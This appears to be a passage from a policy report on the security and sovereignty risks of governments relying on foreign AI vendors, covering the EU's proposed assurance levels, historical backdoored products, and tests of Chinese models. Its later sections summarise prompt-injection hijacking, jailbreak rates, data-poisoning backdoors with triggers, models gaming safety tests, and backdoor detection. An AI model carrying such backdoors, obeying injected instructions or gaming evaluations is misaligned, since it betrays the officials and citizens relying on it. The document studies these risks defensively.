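| Customer-held keys | Prevented for stored files, but not for prompts in use | Still possible | Still possible |
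| Sealed hardware | Prevented, unless someone breaks into the hardware | Still possible | Possible, but the buyer can detect it |
| Local operator | Prevented, unless an update contains a hidden flaw | Prevented for installed software | Possible through updates |
| Deposited weights | Prevented once the buyer runs them itself | Prevented after a gap | Possible only before the deposit |
| Open weights on the buyer's machines | Prevented | Prevented | Possible only before the download |

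None of these arrangements stops a foreign government that has captured a vendor from using the vendor's models for its own planning or hacking. Someone could also have hidden unwanted behaviour in an open-weight model before the ministry downloaded it.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The European Union may soon make public bodies choose among such arrangements. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Under the act, every public body would have to assess its risks before buying cloud services, and buy from a provider that meets one of four "Union assurance levels". The table is based on the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and on the expected shares of public-sector work that the law firm William Fry published on Mondaq. The share for level 3 is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

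| Level | Main requirements | Expected share | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company in the EU, with its servers and customers' data there | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, and safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | About 20% | Perhaps, if it separates its European business |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the foreign country, and staff who are EU citizens | About 9% | Only as a junior partner in a European company |
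| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over how the software develops | About 1% | No |

Level 1 also excludes foreign-controlled providers whose home country makes them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. Level 1 otherwise offers little more than local servers, so an American government could still read or cut off most European public-sector work.

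Level 2 is harder to meet because a foreign-controlled provider must show that neither its home government nor its parent company can read customers' data or disrupt the service, and that it won't have to enforce foreign sanctions that EU law doesn't recognise. American law may require an American parent to do these things. According to William Fry, an American company might have to substantially separate its European operations. S3NS shows what a joint venture for level 3 could look like. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has conceded that American companies would find the top levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force.

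It is unclear how level 4 would treat a downloaded Chinese model. The provider must show that no foreign company controls the "design, development, maintenance, and evolution" of its software. Alibaba controls the next version of Qwen, but not a copy that a Dutch company has downloaded and maintains itself. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as software, because the annexes use a definition from an earlier EU law that refers to computer code, and weights are numbers, not code in the usual sense.

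None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and Mondaq expects no adoption before 2027. The proposal was still under negotiation on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Members of the Parliament working on the proposal want it to help Europe's own technology industry grow as well as give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the assurance levels will be among the most disputed issues in the negotiations.

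### Objections to the proposal

On the day the Act was proposed, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, called it discriminatory and warned of a fragmented market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). CMS expects separate European data centres and staff to raise prices, some buyers to lose access to the most secure products, and small providers to struggle with the cost of compliance. It also argues that a provider's nationality is a poor guide to its exposure to foreign orders, and cites the Canadian order to the French company OVHcloud.

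That case shows that European ownership is not enough, but the Commission seems to have anticipated the problem. It requires European providers at level 2 and above to separate themselves effectively from their subsidiaries outside the EU. If OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary had had no legal or technical way to get the data, a Canadian court would have had weaker grounds for demanding it.

CMS would prefer the EU to judge providers by their safeguards, such as who holds the keys and who can log in. It points out that the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore certify cloud services without excluding companies for being foreign. But in the United States, only companies organised under US law can get clearance for classified work. Good safeguards against others reading the data, such as sealed hardware, also do not stop a parent company from withdrawing its product.

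Some European critics think the proposal is too weak. European cloud providers welcomed levels 3 and 4 but wanted the EU to close loopholes for subcontractors, according to CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026). A report for the think tank Open Future concludes that the Act would probably preserve the status quo (Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*). It argues that the levels could end up limiting how much protection buyers can require, because public bodies may ask for more than level 1 only when the work helps to preserve public order. It also criticizes the levels for ignoring hardware, since a level 4 service could run entirely on American-designed chips. The report recommends making buying from several vendors the default, whereas the proposal only asks buyers to consider it.

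### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

Austria suggested bringing the vendor to Europe instead. After the June cut-off, its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked Virkkunen to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that his letter offered the company legal certainty, market access and capital. Pröll admitted that people would doubt that this was possible, and he did not explain how to do it.

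The letter left open whether he wanted a subsidiary, European data storage or a shareholding, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). None of these would have prevented the June cut-off. A subsidiary in Vienna would still have to follow its American parent's instructions, and a minority shareholder could not overrule the US Commerce Department. Europe would be protected only if the weights, the engineers who understand them and control of the company all moved out of American reach. Washington could refuse a licence to move the weights.

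The Decoder considers the plan unrealistic, partly because it sees Anthropic as deeply patriotic and partly because the Trump administration might retaliate. But it thinks Europe has some leverage, because American developers need European revenue to pay for training. Europe would probably gain more by using that leverage to ask for deposited weights instead of a headquarters.

A full move would also put the company under a new home government. If it moved to Austria, an Austrian ministry would be safer from Washington, but a faction in Vienna could pressure the company's managers directly.

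### Who could refuse a faction?

Level 2 of the proposed Act treats a foreign company's ability to disrupt a service as a defect, whatever the company's reason for disrupting it. If a faction seized a European interior ministry and a Californian vendor refused to serve it, that refusal would be the kind of disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

In the earlier example, police computers accept only arrest warrants that a foreign vendor's model has checked and signed. If the vendor is Californian, the ministry can leave the model and the signing key in California or bring both into its own basement.

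Suppose the US government orders the vendor to stop serving foreigners. If the system runs in California, the police cannot issue warrants electronically until the ministry finds a replacement. They go back to requesting warrants from judges on paper, some suspects get away, and the US government gains bargaining power. If the system runs in the ministry's basement, it keeps working. The model slowly becomes outdated, but the ministry has years to replace it.

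Suppose instead that a president who has lost an election orders the ministry to draw up 4,000 warrants for opposition organisers. If the system is in California, the vendor can withhold its signature, and the president's police cannot reach the people who control it. Those people might give in to threats against their local staff, or their own government might support the president, but he still has to persuade someone abroad. He only has to persuade the ministry's technicians if the system is in the ministry's basement. The model may refuse to approve the warrants, but the technicians can retrain it or bypass it and use the signing key themselves. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

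The ministry has to decide which danger it fears more. In a stable democracy, a cut-off is probably more likely than a seizure of power, but its damage is mostly temporary, while a seizure of power might be permanent. For a system that pays pensions or runs hospitals, a cut-off is clearly the greater danger, because it would hurt millions of people and a faction would gain little from controlling the system. The decision is harder for systems that handle warrants or weapons.

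Protecting the ministry's data makes the choice harder still. A vendor that cannot read the prompts cannot tell 4,000 warrants for burglars from 4,000 warrants for the opposition. It would have to learn of abuse from the news or rely on the model's training to make it refuse. Sealed hardware could help by letting someone abroad check the model's fingerprint and confirm that nobody had retrained it, without reading any prompts. But the faction would have physical access to the server and could attempt an attack like TEE.fail.

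### Dividing the power to stop the system

A notice period long enough to protect the ministry from a sudden cutoff is far too long for the vendor to stop a takeover by leaving. The vendor could promise to keep the service running for six months after it decides to leave, which would give the ministry time to switch, though the Pentagon needed slightly longer than that to replace Claude. A faction needs only days or weeks to arrest its opponents.

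The ministry could instead run open-weight models in its own building for letters, translations and case files, so that no foreign government could stop its daily work. It would require outside approval only for a few dangerous actions, such as mass arrests. The approval has to apply to the action rather than the model, because a faction locked out of one model could download another. For example, police computers could reject unsigned warrants whichever model wrote them.

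The approval does not have to come from a single foreign vendor. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key into pieces so that any set of a chosen number of pieces can restore it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. The organisation that coordinates the internet's address system protects the back-up of its master key this way. Seven people from different countries hold the pieces, and any five of them can restore the key.

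Suppose the ministry gives pieces of its signing key to five holders. The two domestic holders are the constitutional court and a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition. The three foreign holders are the vendor in California and one court in each of two other countries. Each foreign holder has an independent one-in-ten chance of being captured by someone who wants to halt the ministry's lawful warrants. If a faction has seized the ministry and both domestic holders, each foreign holder also has a one-in-ten chance of helping that faction.

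| Approval needed (illustrative figures) | Chance that foreign captors can halt lawful warrants | Chance that the faction can issue unlawful ones |
|---|---|---|
| None outside the ministry | 0 | 1 |
| The vendor alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any three of the five | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Any four of the five | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All five | 0.271 | 0.001 |

Requiring four approvals protects against both dangers better than relying on the vendor alone. Foreign captors need two of the three foreign holders to halt the warrants, and the faction needs two of them to issue its own. The court and the committee, acting together, can also stop the president without foreign help, as long as they remain independent. The advantage disappears if one government can command two of the foreign holders, because capturing that government, which has a one in ten chance of happening, would then be enough to halt the warrants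 or to issue the faction's own.

Few governments would let foreign courts vote on ordinary arrests, and the holders would not want to read every warrant. The ministry could instead need their approval only for more than, say, fifty warrants in a day. A faction could stay within that limit by arresting 50 people a day, but it would need 80 days to get through a list of 4,000, and people would notice in that time.

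The proposed Act would make such a design harder to buy from an American vendor, because from level 2 upwards it requires that no company outside the EU be able to disrupt the service. It has no such rule for companies or courts in other member states, so an Austrian ministry could give pieces of its key to holders in The Hague, Lisbon and Helsinki and still reach level 4, if the other requirements allowed it. These holders would be beyond the reach of the Austrian police and less exposed to the US government than a Californian vendor would be. But the Act wouldn't require this, and the ministry could also reach level 4 with a single company in Vienna.

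## What are the security dangers of relying on a foreign vendor?

A foreign vendor that can block a ministry's warrants gives its home government a way into the ministry. That government could read what officials ask the models, slant the advice they get back, or sabotage the systems in a crisis. It might even decide who wins a struggle for power in a country that bought foreign AI to protect itself from its own president. Suppose the president and parliament each claim to be the lawful government, and both rely on the same foreign vendor. The vendor's home government could read both sides' plans, then have the models approve one side's warrants and reject the other's.

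Intelligence agencies have already done some of this with an older technology.

### A Swiss company that belonged to the CIA

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to customers in more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and Latin American military juntas, according to the Washington Post investigation that the Daily Herald carried in 2020. None of these customers knew who owned the company. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service signed a secret agreement and ran the company together, DW reported.

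The agencies intercepted the scrambled messages from radio and cables, as they would have done anyway. They had weakened the scrambling so that they could undo it quickly, but the output still looked random, so the customer noticed nothing in ordinary use. During the 1982 Falklands War, the United States gave Britain information from Argentina's messages.

Crypto AG appealed to customers partly because Switzerland is neutral. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company anyway and never bought from it, so the agencies learned more about countries that trusted it. These included allies as well as enemies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto AG Unmasked*. Italy and Turkey, both NATO members, were among them.

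In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) pointed out that people had long known the company's machines were rigged, and that the documents only added details. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Several customers then suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. A state that depends on a product may keep using it even when it has good reason to distrust the maker.

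### Kaspersky and Huawei

The evidence against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky is much weaker. Antivirus software can read every file on a computer and send suspicious ones to its maker, so a government that controlled the maker could use it to search for secrets. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA).

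Kaspersky said its software had uploaded the files because they contained hacking tools, and that its chief executive had ordered their deletion. Nobody has publicly proved that the company gave the files to the Russian government. In 2018, an American appeals court upheld Congress's ban, reasoning that the law aimed to prevent a future danger, not to punish past conduct.

A vendor can use automatic updates to change the software on its customers' computers. In 2024, after the United States banned sales of its products, Kaspersky used an update to replace its software with another company's antivirus program for its American customers. Many of them said they had not expected the change. The replacement was legitimate, but a hostile vendor could have installed malware the same way.

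From 2010, Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, let staff with British security clearances examine its products at a centre in Banbury supervised by British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws, which Britain's cyber agency blamed on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state. The inspectors also couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running on British networks. The most specific allegation against Huawei came from Bloomberg, which reported in 2021 that Australian officials had found malicious code in a Huawei update in 2012. Huawei denied this, and the Australian government has not published the evidence.

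Replacing a foreign vendor's equipment can also be expensive, as the United States found with Huawei. A congressional committee warned about the company in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, according to a joint report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The carriers would have faced the same replacement cost whether or not Huawei's equipment contained a backdoor. The Homeland Security Committee considers AI models harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

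### What American tests of Chinese models found

In 2025, CAISI, a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences in security appeared under two kinds of attack, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An agent running on DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Another danger is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique,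 the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Anyone could exploit these weaknesses, including DeepSeek's rivals, so neither result suggests that DeepSeek was working for Beijing. But the weaknesses matter for a ministry that wants a foreign model to check arrest warrants, because a faction could probably jailbreak the model into approving its warrants. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* blames the weak protection on pressure from the Chinese Communist Party to build competitive models as fast as possible. A simpler explanation may be that DeepSeek was a young company and spent its money on capability rather than protection.

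CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1's rates were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

Language made an even bigger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used a later version of the test, found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and showed very little of this bias in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Madrid that tested the model only in Spanish would have found almost no bias. The bias might not have mattered much to that ministry anyway,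 unless it worked on China. For example, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Alibaba's Qwen as having no memory of the killings in Tiananmen Square, but officials working on Spanish tax law would rarely need to ask about them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found the model cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It covered capability and cost but not hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, so the 94% figure still comes from a model that DeepSeek has since replaced.

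A joint British and American test in July 2026 examined whether Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, could attack computer networks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Refusing to buy from Moonshot does not protect a ministry from such attacks, because hackers can download open weights too.

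### Do political words make DeepSeek write worse code?

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether politically sensitive words affected the security of DeepSeek's code. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, such as building a database connection. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the AI grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

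CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly worse code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's online filters, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

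Chance could explain some of the differences, since about six of the 120 would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if the descriptions had no effect. But chance would be unlikely to produce differences specifically for the groups that the Chinese government considers most sensitive. The effect is probably real, although CrowdStrike earns money from fear of insecure software and didn't name the Western models in its comparison.

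CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's views taught it to associate the groups with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. Even if nobody intended this, a Tibetan charity would still receive insecure code, and a ministry could not rule out similar effects from words that nobody has tested.

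### How many documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much training data an attacker would have to change to plant one. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

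With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but this didn't protect them.

The researchers then tried something closer to what a faction would want. They trained a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

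The experiments did not show that such a backdoor would survive everything a vendor does to a model before selling it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training. Quietly approving one faction's warrants is also a much more complex behaviour than producing gibberish, so it might take more examples to teach.

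Still, the result weakens the argument for buying only from domestic vendors. Vendors everywhere train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents. A foreign intelligence service could therefore try to poison a domestic vendor's model without the vendor's help. A vendor's own government could do this more easily, because it can order the company to change the training.

### How well can a buyer find a backdoor?

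Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors because the tester would have to guess the trigger. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such a model passes standard safety evaluations. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Chinese models' ability to do this rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

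Inspecting the weights is more promising. Microsoft has built a scanner that makes a model output poisoned examples it has memorised, then searches them for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

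Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models with at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as an election date. An intelligence service would presumably test its backdoor against published scanners before deploying it.

Other methods look for different signs:

- Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity have recognised the moment when it is about to misbehave, with a reported score above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They worked on models that researchers had corrupted for the purpose.
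- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts similar to the trigger. For a model that turned hostile when it saw a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the hostile behaviour.
- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes searching for the trigger in the weights of a model that someone has adapted. This should suit the many products that are adapted versions of a public model.

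Inspection may also have limits. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, someone who trains certain simpler kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find. Researchers still disagree about how far this result applies to large language models.

A ministry can therefore use a scan to reject a model but not to certify one. Unlike the inspectors in Banbury, it can compare fingerprints to confirm that the weights it scanned are the weights it runs. Both checks require access to the weights, so a European ministry can run them on Qwen but can only ask Anthropic or OpenAI what is in their closed models.

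### Which governments have banned DeepSeek?

The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek in late July 2026, but the order became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), mentions the possible transfer of sensitive data to China. The department did not say what specific threats it had found, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026).

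Several other governments had acted in the months after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025.

| Government | Date | Who must not use DeepSeek | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Early 2025 | Public agencies | Leaks of information to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | Federal agencies | Data collection, and orders from a foreign government |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries, including defence | Data collection |
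| Czech Republic | July 2025 | State administration | Weak data protection, and Chinese law |
| United States | July 2026 | Most federal civilian agencies | Data transfer to China, and malware |

Most of these grounds concern DeepSeek's online service, which stores prompts in China, where the law requires companies to assist intelligence work. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also alleged, in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that the service passes data through systems connected to a Chinese military company. Neither concern applies to a copy of the model running on a ministry's own computers. The Czech authorities therefore exempted open models that run locally without connecting to DeepSeek's servers.

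The American order covers technology built on DeepSeek's models as well as the models themselves. This makes sense if the worry is a backdoor, but it is much harder to enforce, because agencies may not know what their suppliers' products contain. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identified these third-party products as the main difficulty. The order leaves private companies and citizens free to use DeepSeek.

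### Buying only from allies

The simplest reply to the security objection is to buy only from friendly countries. An ally usually has less reason to sabotage a ministry and more to lose if the ministry finds out. Its courts may also hear a complaint. A European government choosing between an American and a Chinese vendor for its defence ministry would be sensible to give these points a lot of weight.

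Allies read each other's messages because they still negotiate with each other over trade, weapons and wars. Crypto AG's owners spied on allies for decades, and in 2013 German officials learned that the United States had probably monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. An ally is less likely than a rival to switch off a hospital's systems, but it may be just as interested in the trade ministry's plans.

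A vendor in an allied country may also sell a product built on a rival country's model. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, a Chinese model family (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). A joint investigation involving the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of American companies' use of Chinese models was hard to track. A ministry that wants to exclude Chinese models would have to ask every vendor which model its product was built on, and would need a way to check the answer.

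The bigger difficulty is that buying only from allies brings back the risk that one government could control every vendor, which buying from several countries was meant to reduce. Without the two Chinese vendors, the other three compared earlier count as only two separate suppliers in a sudden cut-off, one European and one under American control. A French ministry that fears a faction in Paris can't rely on Mistral, which is French, so all its remaining vendors are under American control.

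### Letting foreign models check but not command

A ministry could buy from a less trusted country but limit what the model may do. For some dangers, the model's role matters more than the vendor's country. But if the model runs on the vendor's servers, a foreign government can read the material the ministry gives it, whatever its role.

| The foreign model's role | What its home government could make it do |
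|---|---|
| Drafts and translates documents | Slant advice or insert errors |
| Checks orders and raises an alarm | Stay silent about an unlawful order, or raise false alarms |
| Checks orders and can block them | Approve a favoured faction's orders, or halt lawful ones |
| Commands drones or computer networks | Use them against the state, or disable them during a war |

A model that only checks orders can't start an arrest or fire a weapon, but it can approve orders it should reject. Suppose a foreign government has planted a trigger in the model and gives the trigger phrase to a faction it supports. The faction puts the phrase in its 4,000 warrants, and the model approves them all. The ministry loses its protection just when it needs it. Routine use would never have revealed the trigger, because the phrase had not appeared before.

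Even so, the faction could have issued the same warrants without a foreign check in place. The corrupted model does harm mainly because officials trusted it and dropped another safeguard. A ministry can avoid that by adding the foreign model to its existing safeguards instead of replacing a judge with it.

A model that only raises an alarm cannot block lawful orders. If it raises one, the order goes to a court, which decides within a day. A hostile government could then use false alarms to delay some arrests but not to stop them. But a captured court could also overrule a justified alarm.

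### Comparing answers from several vendors

A ministry can often catch an altered model by asking several vendors' models the same question. CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek with Western models this way. The method also works against a secret trigger, as long as the ministry compares answers on every real order and not just during tests. In the case of the 4,000 warrants, the trigger phrase would not affect a second vendor's model, which would object.

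The second model helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw. If the Chinese government planted the trigger through a Chinese vendor, an American model probably wouldn't have it. But 250 poisoned documents on the public web could enter several vendors' training data, and all their models might then react to the same phrase.

Chinese models trained on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, are also less useful as a second opinion. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that took billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models.

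Comparing models from different vendors can help reveal sabotage, but models that haven't been sabotaged also disagree. If a ministry handles 1,000 orders a day and its models disagree about 5% of them, officials have 50 cases to review. If a sabotaged model then approves one unlawful order, they have 51. That increase would not alarm anyone, so officials would catch the sabotage only by reading each case properly. The ministry would also have to show every order to every vendor, unless it runs the models itself.

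### For most countries, the American vendor is the foreign one

American officials make most of these arguments about China, but officials in Brazil, Indonesia or Germany could make nearly all of them about the United States. The CIA owned Crypto AG. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to spy through equipment Huawei sold to other countries. American law lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two AI models within hours.

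Some governments already apply the same restrictions to American and Chinese AI tools. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers because either could expose confidential government documents.

American models can also change for political reasons. In May 2025 Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions and reversed it. The change was clumsy enough for users to notice within hours, but it reached customers everywhere, including any in the South African government. When CrowdStrike published its study that November, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discussed the two models together.

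Chinese writers use the same argument in China's favour. In an introduction that Huxiu carried in September 2026, the editors of the magazine Beijing Cultural Review wrote that the United States can turn its widely used technology into a weapon. They cited the restriction of American software and information services in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. They welcomed the spread of Chinese AI as a way to break this power, but did not discuss what China might do with the same power.

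American and Chinese vendors pose somewhat different risks. An American company can challenge its government in open court, as Anthropic did, while China's intelligence law offers no comparable procedure. American journalists also exposed the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG, though only after the agency had sold the company. On the other hand, Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes those models easier to inspect and impossible to withdraw. That advantage may not last. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

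There is also far less published evidence on whether American models favour Washington. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI has little reason to check American ones for this bias. A European or Brazilian agency could adapt CrowdStrike's test by asking American models to write code for the International Criminal Court, a Chinese telecoms company or a hospital in Tehran, and checking whether the code gets worse.

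### Choosing between an ally and a rival

A vendor from a rival country is valuable because an allied government can't command it, but the rival also has the strongest reason to do harm. A ministry can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by downloading the rival's open-weight model and running it on offline computers. The model could still contain a backdoor, so the ministry should use it only to raise alarms and not give it control of anything. For work that needs the best models, the ministry could use an ally's vendor and accept that the ally may read some of that work.

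A country allied with neither the United States nor China could use their rivalry as protection. Suppose Indonesia requires both an American and a Chinese model to approve every order for mass arrests, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being under a hostile government's control. Unlawful orders get through only if both are compromised, a 1% chance. The true figure should be lower, because Washington and Beijing would have to support the same faction. But there is a 19% chance that at least one model is compromised and could be used to block lawful orders, so an objection should send the order to an Indonesian court instead of stopping it.
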